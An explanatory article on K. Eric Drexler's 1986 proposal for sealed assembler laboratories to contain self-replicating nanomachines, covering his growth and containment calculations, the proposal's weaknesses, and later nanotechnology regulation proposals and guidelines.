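# Drexler's sealed assembler laboratories: a 1986 proposal for confining dangerous nanotechnology research

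## What problem was the sealed laboratory meant to solve?

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a containment device that would let people experiment freely with molecular machines, including machines that could copy themselves. It would be a closed, microscopic workspace that lets out information but no matter, and that burns its own contents if anything breaches its wall.

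Nobody has built a sealed assembler laboratory, and the machines that Drexler wanted to put inside it do not exist either. In 1986 he was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writing for general readers about a technology that he thought was inevitable and could be lethal if it was misused or an accident happened. In letters that Baum published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler traced the idea to a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories building smaller factories, down to machines that make products with every atom in its place. Drexler called this "nanotechnology". When chemists and funding agencies began using the word for many other kinds of work, he switched to "molecular manufacturing", meaning the use of molecular machines to make products by guiding chemical reactions.

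### Machines that copy themselves

An assembler, in Drexler's sense, is a programmable molecular machine that builds structures by placing atoms or small groups of atoms. The glossary of *Engines of Creation* likens it to a computer-driven machine shop. A replicator is anything that can make a copy of itself, but the glossary notes that it can evolve only if it passes changes on to its copies, a distinction that matters for safety. A rabbit, for example, can pass on a change in its genes but not a notch in its ear.

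Chapter 4 of the book sketches a design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints it at length. The assembler is a box of about a million atoms with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape that controls where the arm moves and when it changes tools. Conveyors bring in energy and raw material. To copy itself, the system also needs more arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer. The computer alone takes about 100 million atoms. Drexler put the total below 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave room for error.

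Drexler assumed that an assembler could place a million atoms per second. He reasoned that fast enzymes already process almost a million molecules per second, and that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times faster. At that rate, placing a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium needs to replicate under good conditions.

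If its copies stayed idle, a single machine copying itself every 1,000 seconds would make 36 copies in ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. If every copy also makes copies, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2^(*t*/1000) after *t* seconds. Ten hours then gives 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is 68,719,476,736, so Drexler's "over 68 billion" is correct.

His further figures are also correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the 68 billion machines together weigh little more than a milligram. But they would pass a ton at the 66th doubling, after about 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth at the 138th, after about 38 hours. Drexler gave these times as "less than a day" and "less than two days", and added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then.

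The danger depends more on what a replicator can consume than on how fast it copies itself. An arm a thousand times slower than assumed would take eleven and a half days per copy and would still produce 68 billion machines in about fourteen months. Growth stops when the food runs out. A replicator that can live only on the chemicals in its bottle is harmless once the bottle is empty, but one that can digest leaves, soil and plankton can keep multiplying until it has used them up.

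### Gray goo and the period of danger

Chapter 11 discusses the second case. Drexler wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial "bacteria" that eat anything could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People following the subject called this the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be gray or gooey, but the name emphasizes that those able to displace other life might be about as interesting as crabgrass. Drexler thought replicators were potentially worse than nuclear weapons, because bombs require rare isotopes and a lot of special hardware, while a single replicating speck made of ordinary elements could be enough to cause such a disaster. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

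An assembler dropped on the laboratory floor would have perhaps two of the five abilities that a gray goo machine would need. Freitas and Merkle quote the list of five from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small policy group. A single tiny machine would have to move through the environment, have a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its complete blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever it finds into simple feedstock, and turn that feedstock into more machines.

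By 2004, Drexler had concluded that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines. Around 2015, he told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for its brief investigation of the field, that gray goo could not arise by accident and would have to be designed deliberately. If he was right, the remaining danger comes mostly from people who want to do harm, so a sealed laboratory has to be judged on how well it guards against them as well as against accidents.

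Drexler argued for containment because he believed there would have to be a period when dangerous replicators were possible but defences against them did not yet exist. He expected the defences themselves to consist of assembler-built machines, so nobody could build them until dangerous replicators had become possible too. He also held that designing one dangerous replicator is far simpler than designing a system able to stop all of them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He thought that working out defences on paper beforehand would shorten the gap but could not close it.

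This argument is an analogy, but a reasonable one, and later writers did little to undermine it. In a 2000 analysis summarised in his book with Merkle, Freitas found that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy, which is close to what Drexler had said. The length of the period is much less certain. The five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed, including Drexler, thought it extremely unlikely that dangerous abilities would surprise a close observer of the field, unless somebody developed them in a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such early warning would give defenders years that the 1986 scenario, with its sudden "assembler breakthrough", does not assume they will have.

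### What the leading force should do

Drexler addressed his advice to the organisation or state that develops assemblers first. He called it the leading force and supposed that a government or group of governments would control it. Its task is to get through the period of danger without letting a single harmful replicator loose, and chapter 11 gives it a series of tactics for doing this.

The leading force can begin by isolating its early replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Drexler did not think this would be hard, because simple replicators have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape.

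Researchers can also build replicators that would be harmless if they escaped. A counter inside the machine can stop it after a fixed number of copies. The machine can also be made to depend on an artificial "vitamin", a compound not found in nature, so that it could not keep working outside the laboratory. Evolution might in principle undo both safeguards, so Drexler wanted to prevent that too. The machine would carry spare copies of its instructions, compare them to repair errors, and shut down long before damage could build up into a lasting change. He noted that most computer programs fail when altered at random instead of turning into slightly different programs, and that replicators could be just as brittle. These safeguards work well against accidents but do very little against abuse, since anyone able to program a replicator freely can leave out the counter.

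Drexler therefore argued that the leading force should not hand out freely programmable machines. He proposed giving the public limited assemblers, which would make only preset products and either could not copy themselves or could do so only a fixed number of times. They would provide most of what people want from the technology, cheap and excellent goods, and their owners could not use them for anything else.

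Consumers might be content with assemblers that make only a fixed list of products, but scientists and engineers would not be, because research consists largely of making new things. A chemist trying a new molecular tool or a physician with an idea for a repair device needs an assembler that will build whatever the program specifies, and such an assembler could equally build the first speck of gray goo. If the leading force supplied these assemblers, it would release the technology it set out to contain. Refusing would block most of the research that would make assemblers worth having, and would give everyone refused a reason to develop their own.

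Drexler proposed the sealed laboratory to solve this problem. Researchers could build anything inside it, but the objects would stay there and only data would come out. Limited assemblers, by contrast, would restrict what people could make.

The plan's last two tactics are secrecy and active shields. The leading force hides its design records so that others cannot simply repeat the steps that led to the first assemblers. It uses the time gained by this and the earlier tactics to develop active shields, which are automated defences made of nanomachines. These would patrol the environment somewhat as white blood cells patrol the body, with built-in limits to keep anyone from using them for attack. Drexler compared developing a shield to running both sides of an arms race on a laboratory scale. Researchers have to design hostile replicators to find out whether the shield stops them, and that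 work needs a strong container more than any other.

### Where assemblers stand now

All of this assumes that assemblers are possible, which many chemists doubted. The best known of these skeptics was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he raised two objections in *Scientific American*. He argued that a machine would have to hold every atom in a reaction to control it, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into so small a space because they are made of atoms themselves. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and could not be released.

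Drexler replied, in the letters that Baum printed, that none of his proposals contained such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms within each molecule would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon, steel or most of the other materials modern industry depends on. Drexler said he was not proposing to use enzymes either. Conveyors and positioning arms would replace the solvents and random motion used in a flask, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not react. Smalley ended the exchange unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but most of the time the wrong one, and that only "a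 very, very short list" of reactions can be made to work this way.

Official reviewers did not settle whether such machines were possible. According to Open Philanthropy, the Royal Society saw no evidence that they were. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but thought that nobody could yet predict the speeds and error rates such systems would reach. It recommended funding experiments.

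Some of those experiments have now been done. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company where Freitas and Merkle have joined the research, uses an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. A standard one moves a sharp tip over a flat surface, but this one moves a flat silicon chip over a surface of tall, upright molecules, each of which serves as both a probe and a tool. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used tools that carry a pair of carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. They knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip to make a reactive site, removed the iodine, aligned the tool with the site and switched off the voltage. Then they brought the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed. When they pulled back, the carbon pair stayed on the chip.

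It worked in 184 of 197 attempts. Cowie and colleagues then placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X and lengthened pairs already in place into chains of four.

In a companion experiment on bare silicon, with no prepared site, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead, which partly supports Smalley's prediction of unwanted reactions. Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool, replacing a germanium atom with a carbon atom and shortening the legs, and the new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials. Drexler had advised in 2003 that researchers change the conditions when a reaction gives the wrong product. The reactions all took place on dry surfaces in a vacuum, which also counts against Smalley's view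 that such precise chemistry needs a liquid. His claim that only a short list of reactions would work has held up better, because the company has so far shown only a handful of operations.

In related work, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to make custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

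None of this is an assembler. The newsletter essay *Mechanosynthesis* acknowledges as much about the Ottawa experiments, and Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal. The carbon work takes place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and each tool places only one pair of atoms before the operators switch to a new tool. At the success rate for single pairs, a run of a hundred placements would be error-free about once in a thousand tries, and a replicator of the size Drexler assumed would need half a billion placements.

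## How would the laboratory work, and what could still get out?

Drexler described the laboratory as a thumb-sized computer accessory with a plug at the bottom and a serial number on its surface. He imagined ordinary people owning one. Children would use the atoms inside as a construction set, hobbyists would swap programs for building gadgets, and chemists and engineers would run experiments. Biomedical researchers would test early cell-repair machines in versions built around a biological sample. The container would therefore have to withstand attacks by owners who could keep it for years and work on it in private.

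### From the plug to the workspace

Just above the plug sits a tiny, powerful computer that simulates molecules. The owner's own computer shows the simulation in three dimensions, with atoms as coloured balls. The owner steers a simulated assembler arm with a joystick, or writes a program that moves it much faster. The simulation always turns out right because, as the owner moves simulated molecules, the tiny computer makes a real arm move real ones. It checks the result when necessary and corrects the picture. The owner gets true experimental results while touching only the controls.

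The other end of the thumb-sized device holds a layered sphere. Fine wires run through all the layers, carrying power and signals between the computer and the centre. The outermost layer consists of sensors. Under it lies a thick shell of diamond composite, prestressed so that its outer part is in tension and its inner part in compression. Gunmakers prestress cannon barrels in a similar way, because pressure from inside must cancel the compression before it can start to pull the inner wall apart.

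The next layers are thermal insulation and the demolition charge, a hollow ball the size of a peppercorn. The charge is made of microscopic blocks of metal and oxidizer, with electrical igniters running through them. It surrounds a smaller composite shell, a second set of sensors and, at the center, the workspace, a round cavity no wider than a human hair.

Either set of sensors can fire the charge. The outer set responds to someone drilling in, and the inner set to something digging out. Each set has many redundant layers, so one can make up for a flaw in another. The wires cross every layer, so they might offer a way out. Drexler pointed out in an endnote that they can also act as sensors, because a machine eating its way out along a wire would disturb the current, which could set off the igniters.

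A false alarm destroys the owner's experiment and laboratory but releases nothing, so the makers can set the sensors to trigger at the slightest sign of trouble. The operators of a large building full of people and equipment could hardly do the same.

### Checking the scale

Drexler wrote that the workspace would have room for millions of assemblers and thousands of trillions of atoms, and that the protective layers would be about a million times the size of its contents. The calculations that follow are not his, but they support his figures.

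A spherical workspace 50 micrometres across, about the width of a fine hair, has a volume of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres. Diamond contains 1.76 × 10²⁹ atoms per cubic metre, so the workspace would hold about 10¹⁶ atoms if it were filled with diamond. A charge 5 millimetres across is 100 times as wide as the workspace, so it has a million times the volume.

A runaway replicator's descendants would soon outgrow the workspace. Freitas and Merkle describe a smaller assembler that Drexler outlined in 1992, with about 100 moving parts and 2 × 10⁷ atoms. About 500 million of these would use up 10¹⁶ atoms. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, a single one would reach that number after about 29 doublings, or about eight hours.

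This estimate combines the size of the 1992 machine with the speed Drexler assumed in 1986. The 1992 machine performs only about 200 operations per second and needs about a day to build something as complex as itself, so 29 doublings would take about a month. The machines would also run out of room well before they numbered 500 million. Each is mostly hollow and occupies a box about 100 nanometres across, and only 65 million such boxes fit into the workspace. The machines build from molecules in a surrounding liquid, and the discarded parts of those molecules typically take up more room than the product.

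The difference between a night and a month hardly matters for safety. Growth stops at the wall in either case because no new atoms come in.

Drexler returned to the idea in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), written with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. The book compares a centimetre of wall around a device a micrometre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person. The proportions are right, since a centimetre is 10,000 times the size of the device, and 10,000 times a person's height is about 17 kilometres.

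But the conclusion that such a wall would be "just as hard to penetrate" is too reassuring, because people do dig tunnels that long, given time and tools, and an assembler might have the right tools. Digging a tunnel 100 nanometres wide through a centimetre of diamond would mean removing about 1.8 × 10¹³ atoms. An arm that could remove atoms as fast as Drexler thought it could place them, a million per second, would finish in about 200 days, if it could also get rid of the debris. Several arms working together would need less time. Thickness alone would only delay an escape, so containment depends on the sensors detecting the digging and the charge then working.

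### How hot would the charge burn?

Drexler expected the charge to burn in a fraction of a second into a gas of metal oxides, denser than water and "almost as hot as the surface ...". He claimed that the tiny blaze would heat the workspace beyond the melting point of every possible substance and then cool quickly, and that the diamond shell would hold in the pressure.

The surface of the Sun is at about 5,770 kelvin, while the most heat-resistant materials known melt at roughly 4,200 to 4,400 kelvin. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *The Highest Melting Point Material*, cite a measurement of 4,256 kelvin for a tantalum carbide. In their own simulations of mixtures of hafnium, tantalum, carbon and nitrogen, the highest melting point was 4,236 kelvin. A charge that burned at even three quarters of the Sun's surface temperature would only just reach the top of that melting range.

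Ordinary thermite, a mixture of aluminium and iron oxide, would fail. In *A Survey of Combustible Metals, Thermites, and Intermetallics for Pyrotechnic Applications*, Fischer and Grubelich (1996) calculated that it reaches 3,135 kelvin if one counts the heat that melting and boiling absorb, and 4,057 kelvin if one ignores it. Measurements gave 2,800 to 3,000 kelvin.

*Thermite reactivity with ball milled aluminum-zirconium fuel particles* (Woodruff, Wainwright and colleagues, 2020) calculates a flame temperature of 4,930 kelvin for zirconium in pure oxygen, compared with 3,732 kelvin for aluminium. The zirconium figure is several hundred degrees above the melting points of the best carbides, but it assumes complete combustion. The oxidizer matters as much as the metal. For a solid mixture of aluminium, zirconium and molybdenum oxide, the paper calculates only about 3,840 kelvin. Drexler specified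 blocks of metal and oxidizer without naming either, and his claim holds only if the oxidizer comes close to supplying pure oxygen.

These numbers all assume that the burning material can expand freely, so confinement would change them. In a closed shell the gas can't lose energy by expanding, and high pressure makes boiling harder, so the charge should get hotter than it would in the open. Pressure also affects melting points. *Metastability and Ostwald Step Rule in the Crystallisation of Diamond and Graphite* (2025) examines the point where diamond, graphite and liquid carbon can exist together, at about 125,000 atmospheres. Extrapolated melting curves put the temperature there at 4,400 to 4,800 kelvin, and diamond's melting point rises with further pressure. The charge would probably not produce that much pressure. Zirconium oxide vapour as dense as water would exert about 3,300 atmospheres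 at 4,930 kelvin if it behaved like an ideal gas, and more if it were denser. But carbon is the main material of the machines Drexler had in mind, and the claim about "every possible substance" has less margin than it seems to.

Heat can disable a molecular machine without melting it, because the machine's function depends on the arrangement of its atoms. Diamond begins to turn into graphite at less than half the temperature of the zirconium flame. At the energy content Woodruff and colleagues give for their solid mixture, a 5-millimetre ball would release a little over 1,000 joules, about as much as a burning wooden match. Vaporising a workspace full of diamond would take only about a hundredth of a joule.

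The speed is plausible too. Loose powders of the same mixture burned at 1 to 5 centimetres per second, depending on particle size. A flame moving at 4 centimetres per second would cross the charge in an eighth of a second, and igniters spread throughout the charge would shorten that time. In an eighth of a second, one of Drexler's arms could place 125,000 atoms, less than one per cent of the atoms in the 1992 assembler.

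Engineers already use thermite to destroy electronic hardware, one of the applications Fischer and Grubelich list. For sealed devices, they recommend mixtures that leave solid or liquid products, because gas builds up pressure. Drexler could not avoid gas, since metal oxides boil at the temperatures he wanted. He needed the strong diamond shell partly to withstand the pressure from the safety device.

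The fire is one of the better-supported parts of the proposal. Much less is known about the sensors, because nobody can test them against machines that do not exist. An attacker could also buy many identical laboratories and try a different way out of each. Each failed attempt would burn one laboratory, but the attacker would keep the data recorded up to that point.

### Who holds the first assemblers?

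The sealed laboratory could not contain the first assemblers, because people would need assemblers to build its computer, layered sensors and diamond shells. A common summary of the proposal, that people would develop assemblers only inside sealed laboratories, is therefore wrong and obscures a serious gap.

During that time, the leading force would have to rely on cruder measures, such as several walls, remote sites and secrecy. *Regulating Nanotechnology Development*, which David Forrest wrote for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1989, treated this gap as a separate phase and made closing it an important goal. Forrest worried more about theft than escape, because he thought an escaped assembler would do little harm unless somebody had designed it to work outdoors, whereas a thief could reprogram a stolen one.

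The developers would also have to find out whether the first sealed laboratory worked. To test it properly, they would have to put a machine designed to escape inside it, with no proven container to put around the test. They could start with weak machines and keep the whole experiment behind ordinary walls, but they could not rely on a containment technology they were still inventing.

Some unrestricted assemblers would remain outside even after the laboratories worked, since someone has to manufacture the laboratories and turn successful designs into goods. Forrest remarked that assemblers in a sealed box are "not much good if you want to get a finished product out". He proposed that producers make approved designs with "open" assemblers under heavy security. Drexler's own answer was the limited assembler, but someone would have to make that too. The sealed laboratory could reduce the number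 of people who need access to a freely programmable assembler in the open, but not to zero.

### Designs can leave

The laboratory would let information out but not matter. Researchers would need that information to learn from their experiments, but it could include complete instructions for building a replicator. A user could build one inside, watch it copy itself, correct its faults and save the finished design without setting off a sensor.

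A file containing the design for a dangerous replicator is harmless as long as nobody outside the laboratory can build the replicator. The proposal therefore depends on the public having only limited assemblers that cannot make one.

Drexler conceded in an endnote that users might get around the confinement by designing machines that can make assemblers but can be built without them. A user would work out how to get from widely available tools to a first unrestricted assembler, then carry out the steps outside the laboratory. Forrest thought that advances in chemistry, protein engineering, molecular biology or scanning tunnelling microscopy could each bring such an assembler closer. The carbon-placing experiments in Ottawa are early steps of this kind. Progress there depends on testing which molecular tools work as intended, and someone with a sealed laboratory could test thousands in an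 afternoon.

This is the proposal's most serious weakness, and the wall was not designed to address it. It also helps the people who now seem most dangerous, those planning a deliberate release, because the laboratory would give them a first-rate workshop.

The first of Drexler's three replies was public review. People would examine a new design for safety before anyone programmed limited assemblers to make it, and the pause between invention and release would help catch deadly surprises. This works well for an honest inventor who has overlooked something, but it does nothing about a design that its inventor never submits.

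He also argued that the workspaces would be too small for developing large systems. This is partly right, because a microscope, a chemical plant or a vat of engineered bacteria does not fit into a space the width of a hair. A user therefore could not practice every step of developing an assembler, starting with ordinary equipment. Some of the work would have to happen outside, where it would be slower and perhaps easier to notice. But the user could still perfect the molecular parts and develop the assembler itself inside the laboratory, which would have room for tens of millions of assemblers.

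In his third reply, Drexler conceded that none of these tactics was meant to work forever. He valued the laboratories partly because they would let the whole of society prepare for the day when someone else learned to build something dangerous. *Unbounding the Future* likewise assumes that somebody will eventually escape regulation and make new weapons, and that the chief purpose of the rules is "to buy time" for defences.

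That is the most convincing of the three, but it leaves open whether the laboratories would gain or lose time. They would speed up the many defenders, along with any hidden attackers, who are few. They would weaken the motive for building independent assemblers, since most researchers would already have what they wanted. But they would also make independent development easier for the minority who still had a motive. Drexler was betting that the first two effects would outweigh the last. He offered no estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could have made one in 1986.

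Instead of a device on every desk, the 1991 book describes a researcher in Texas running experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine. This makes the container a little more secure, because users never hold it and so cannot take it apart at leisure. The operator would answer to the authorities for keeping everything but information inside. But the operator would also promise customers the secrecy of a Swiss bank, so nobody would necessarily see what they were designing, and designs could still leave the laboratory as before.

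### Contests between threats and shields

The strongest reason for accepting these risks is that designers could test active shields in the laboratories and let them fail safely. They would run Drexler's small-scale arms race there, building attackers and defenders and testing them against each other. If an attacker defeated a shield, the designers would study the record, improve the shield and test it again. With assemblers doing the construction and computers helping with the design, the designers could run many rounds in the time an ordinary weapons programme needs for one.

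The laboratory suits this work because the consequences of a failed defense stay inside. A replicator that overruns every defender still has only a speck of matter to consume, and the designers can burn everything inside.

The size of the workspace limits what these contests can test. Forrest pointed out that a shield could be fine-grained, with several defensive machines in every cubic micrometre of matter on the planet. It could also be much coarser and cheaper, but would then allow more local damage before help arrived. At three machines per cubic micrometre, a hair-wide workspace would hold nearly 200,000 defenders, enough for a realistic battle. It would be too small to reproduce a shield with one defender per cubic millimetre, because it has only about a fifteen-thousandth of that volume. The designers could still test whether a defender recognises and destroys an attacker at close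 range, but not whether it arrives in time, or whether the shield copes with wind, soil and an outbreak in several places at once. A coarse shield's success would depend on these abilities, and testing them would take either larger containers or simulation.

The contests also make the export of designs more dangerous. To improve the shield, its designers need a detailed record of every attacker that beat it. Until they have fixed the weakness and updated the shield everywhere, that record is a tested plan for defeating it. Drexler's plan allowed the leading force to keep such work secret. But secrecy lets fewer outsiders check the shield, and he had counted on the creativity of all of society to find its faults.

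## How did the idea shape proposed rules for nanotechnology?

Drexler left the legal details of his 1986 advice to others, and David Forrest addressed them in his 1989 paper. Forrest assumed that the United States would develop the sealed laboratory at the same time as the assembler, and would also build an active shield. His rules are stricter or looser depending on which of these exist at the time.

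### Forrest's four phases

Forrest borrowed from the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires anyone planning to make a new chemical to notify the US Environmental Protection Agency first. He wanted developers to give similar notice before building certain assembler-based machines, even in a laboratory. The requirement would cover any machine that could substantially alter its surroundings by itself (his example was steel-eating termites) or copy itself in nature, including inside a human body.

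He rejected a ban because small laboratories are easy to hide and because so many branches of science lead towards assemblers that a ban would have to cover a large part of research. He also did not trust lawsuits to keep developers careful, because no company could pay for the loss of the biosphere and no one would survive to claim damages.

Phase 1 is the period before assemblers exist, which has not yet ended. Industry, users and the public would work out safety standards together, and the government would set up an agency to enforce them before the first assembler works. Forrest preferred early standards that specify a result and leave the method to the developer, such as a rule that an assembler must stop after 20 generations. By then a single machine would have become about a million, which together would weigh about 20 billionths of a gram at Drexler's figure of a billion atoms each.

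Phase 2 begins with the first working assembler and lasts until sealed laboratories are ready. It is the most dangerous phase because assemblers exist but there is no container to hold them or shield to stop them. Forrest's main fear was theft, so he proposed heavy security and closer monitoring than in any other phase. Inspectors would be stationed at the most important development centres and visit the others. They would be well-paid experts who worked in teams and changed posts periodically, which would make them harder to corrupt. He also wanted outside inspection of military work, because the government had a poor record of policing its own nuclear plants and biological defence research.

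Companies could already sell some products in phase 2. Existing agencies would review a pocket supercomputer with no assembler inside, while a specialist agency would examine a machine that makes only food. Products containing self-copying assemblers would face the strictest review and might have to wait until people could test them in sealed laboratories.

Those laboratories become available in phase 3, and most of the close monitoring ends. Anyone may experiment inside one, and heavy security remains only around the "open" assemblers that manufacture approved designs. Forrest saw that the owners of these assemblers could undercut almost every other manufacturer, so he suggested regulating the assemblers as public utilities, with fair access for individuals and companies. An open assembler could build one limited assembler for a product, and that machine could make as many copies as people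 wanted, so the open assemblers would not need to make goods in bulk.

In phase 4 the active shield works, assemblers become widely available outside the laboratories, and many of the remaining controls lapse.

The plan therefore depends on the sealed laboratory, because once it exists the government can stop watching most researchers. Forrest expected few people to build their own assemblers once they had a legal place to experiment and a way to get their designs made. But designs can leave a sealed laboratory, so anyone still determined to build an assembler would have a better chance of succeeding just as the plan withdrew most of the inspectors. Forrest also suggested a separate national security task force to look for secret projects, and in phase 3 it would have mattered more than the inspectors.

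### Experimental devices and approved products

In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler and his co-authors dropped the timetable and divided nanomachines into two classes, experimental devices and approved products. Researchers could build experimental devices almost freely, but only inside sealed laboratories. Once a device passed inspection, it became an approved product that special-purpose machines could make cheaply for everyone. Neither the products nor the machines making them could copy themselves. Ralph Merkle, whom the book quotes, thought regulation should focus on self-replication and that ordinary laws were enough for devices without it.

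Confining all experiments to supervised remote laboratories would also make illegal work easier to recognise. An inspector who found an unapproved device outside a laboratory would not have to work out what its owner meant to do with it.

The book warns against rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too loose. It argues that if researchers had to break the rules to get anything done, some would work in secret and respect for the law would decline.

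### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit educational organisation that Drexler founded in 1986. It and its research-focused sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999 to draft safety guidelines for nanotechnology. The twelve participants included Drexler, Merkle and Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, who led most of the later revisions to the guidelines.

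The group was still debating whether its draft was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued for relinquishment, or giving up the development of technologies he considered too dangerous, including self-replicating nanotechnology. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, called the article a "Luddite jeremiad", although he wanted a global body to regulate such technologies. The drafters invited Joy to a workshop session in May. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, and Jacobstein added a milder version, in which developers who certified that they followed the Guidelines might get an insurance discount.

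The Foresight Institute published the resulting guidelines in June 2000 as version 3.7. The drafters argued against a ban on the grounds that, even if it were 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology anyway. This is a fair objection to relying on a ban alone, but it applies even more strongly to voluntary guidelines, which the same 0.01 per cent could ignore without breaking any law.

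The central rule of version 3.7 of the Guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the design rules place the safeguards inside the machine. A replicator might depend on an artificial "vitamin", as Drexler had proposed in 1986, or on instructions broadcast from outside, or it might stop working on a set date. If it carried its own blueprint, the designer should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would turn it into nonsense. This would prevent replicators from evolving, because evolution depends on small errors that leave a working machine. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had warned about self-reproducing machines in 1972, found encryption the most interesting idea in the document. But Freitas and Merkle report that he thought the Guidelines as a whole "a bit too cautious".

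The drafters also discouraged mutation "outside of sealed laboratory conditions", a faint trace of Drexler's idea. Version 3.7 does not require the microscopic workspace, diamond shell or demolition charge of his device, and a well-sealed ordinary room could satisfy the wording. The phrase may not have come from Drexler. Freitas and Merkle quote a description of American restrictions on oil-eating bacteria that uses nearly the same words, and the drafters openly took the US recombinant DNA guidelines as their model.

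Drexler's distinction between making products and developing new machines survived much better. Under version 3.7, access to finished products should be unrestricted unless they threaten global security, but only "responsible actors" who agreed to the Guidelines should get the technology for developing them. The 1991 scheme would have let almost anyone experiment because the container made it unnecessary to trust them, whereas the drafters had no container to rely on and had to decide whom to trust.

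### From guidelines towards law

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, had attended the Monterey workshop. His 2003 law review article, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, compared prohibition, restriction of the work to the military, and modest regulation combined with strong civilian research. He discussed problems with prohibition and with military classification, which would have resembled the secrecy of Drexler's leading force. His model for modest regulation was early biotechnology. He also warned that strict rules for new risks can increase the total risk, for example by keeping a safer technology from replacing an older one.

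Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified before the House Science Committee in April 2003. An amendment to a nanotechnology bill then took some of its wording from the Guidelines. The House version of the bill called for a study of whether the United States needed safety standards for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies, among other things.

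The final law, as the National Academies reproduced it, orders a study of whether molecular self-assembly is feasible and another of standards for responsible development. The second study's listed subjects include self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release. Freitas and Merkle mistakenly wrote that the law kept only the first study. The National Research Council held a workshop for the second in March 2005, and its *A Matter of Size* (2006) has a chapter on responsible development. The drafters therefore got some of their concerns into a federal statute, but it imposed no rules on anyone who might build a replicator.

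### Factories without replicators

By then Drexler had changed his mind about what such rules should cover. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without small, self-contained replicators.

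Their alternative was a factory about the size of a desktop printer. Simple fixed robot arms would make tiny parts, which other machines would join into larger and larger pieces to form the finished product. Production could still grow exponentially, because factories could make the tools for more factories. But no part could work alone. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, compared an arm pulled out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The factory as a whole could not move around or digest leaves and soil, two of the abilities gray goo would need, and it would stop without purified raw materials. The early machines used to develop such factories would also be unable to operate by themselves.

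If engineers follow this path, the risk of the accident that the sealed laboratory was meant to prevent largely disappears. Forrest's phase 2 also becomes less dangerous, because the first assemblers would be parts of bench equipment and could not multiply if they came loose. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name. By then he worried mainly about how people would choose to use the technology while competing for wealth and power.

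Deliberate abuse remains possible, even without replicators. Phoenix thought a far more serious danger was that a convenient factory could make powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities and start an arms race or a war. A sealed laboratory would do little to prevent this, because large factories outside it would make the weapons. Drexler's limited assemblers would matter more here, though the laboratory would still be useful for testing active shields.

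The 2004 argument depends on what a sensible manufacturer would want, but others might also have a use for replicators. Kurzweil believed that defensive machines would eventually have to copy themselves, because otherwise too few could reach an outbreak of hostile replicators in time. If he was right, the designers of an active shield would have a legitimate reason to develop the replicators that Phoenix and Drexler thought nobody needed.

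### Versions 4 and 6

Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines after the paper appeared. The Foresight Institute's version 4, from October 2004, consists mainly of three scorecards on which professionals, industry and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. Professionals and companies are now supposed to design manufacturing systems without self-replicating machines, and to avoid any other use of self-replicating systems "except in approved and controlled circumstances".

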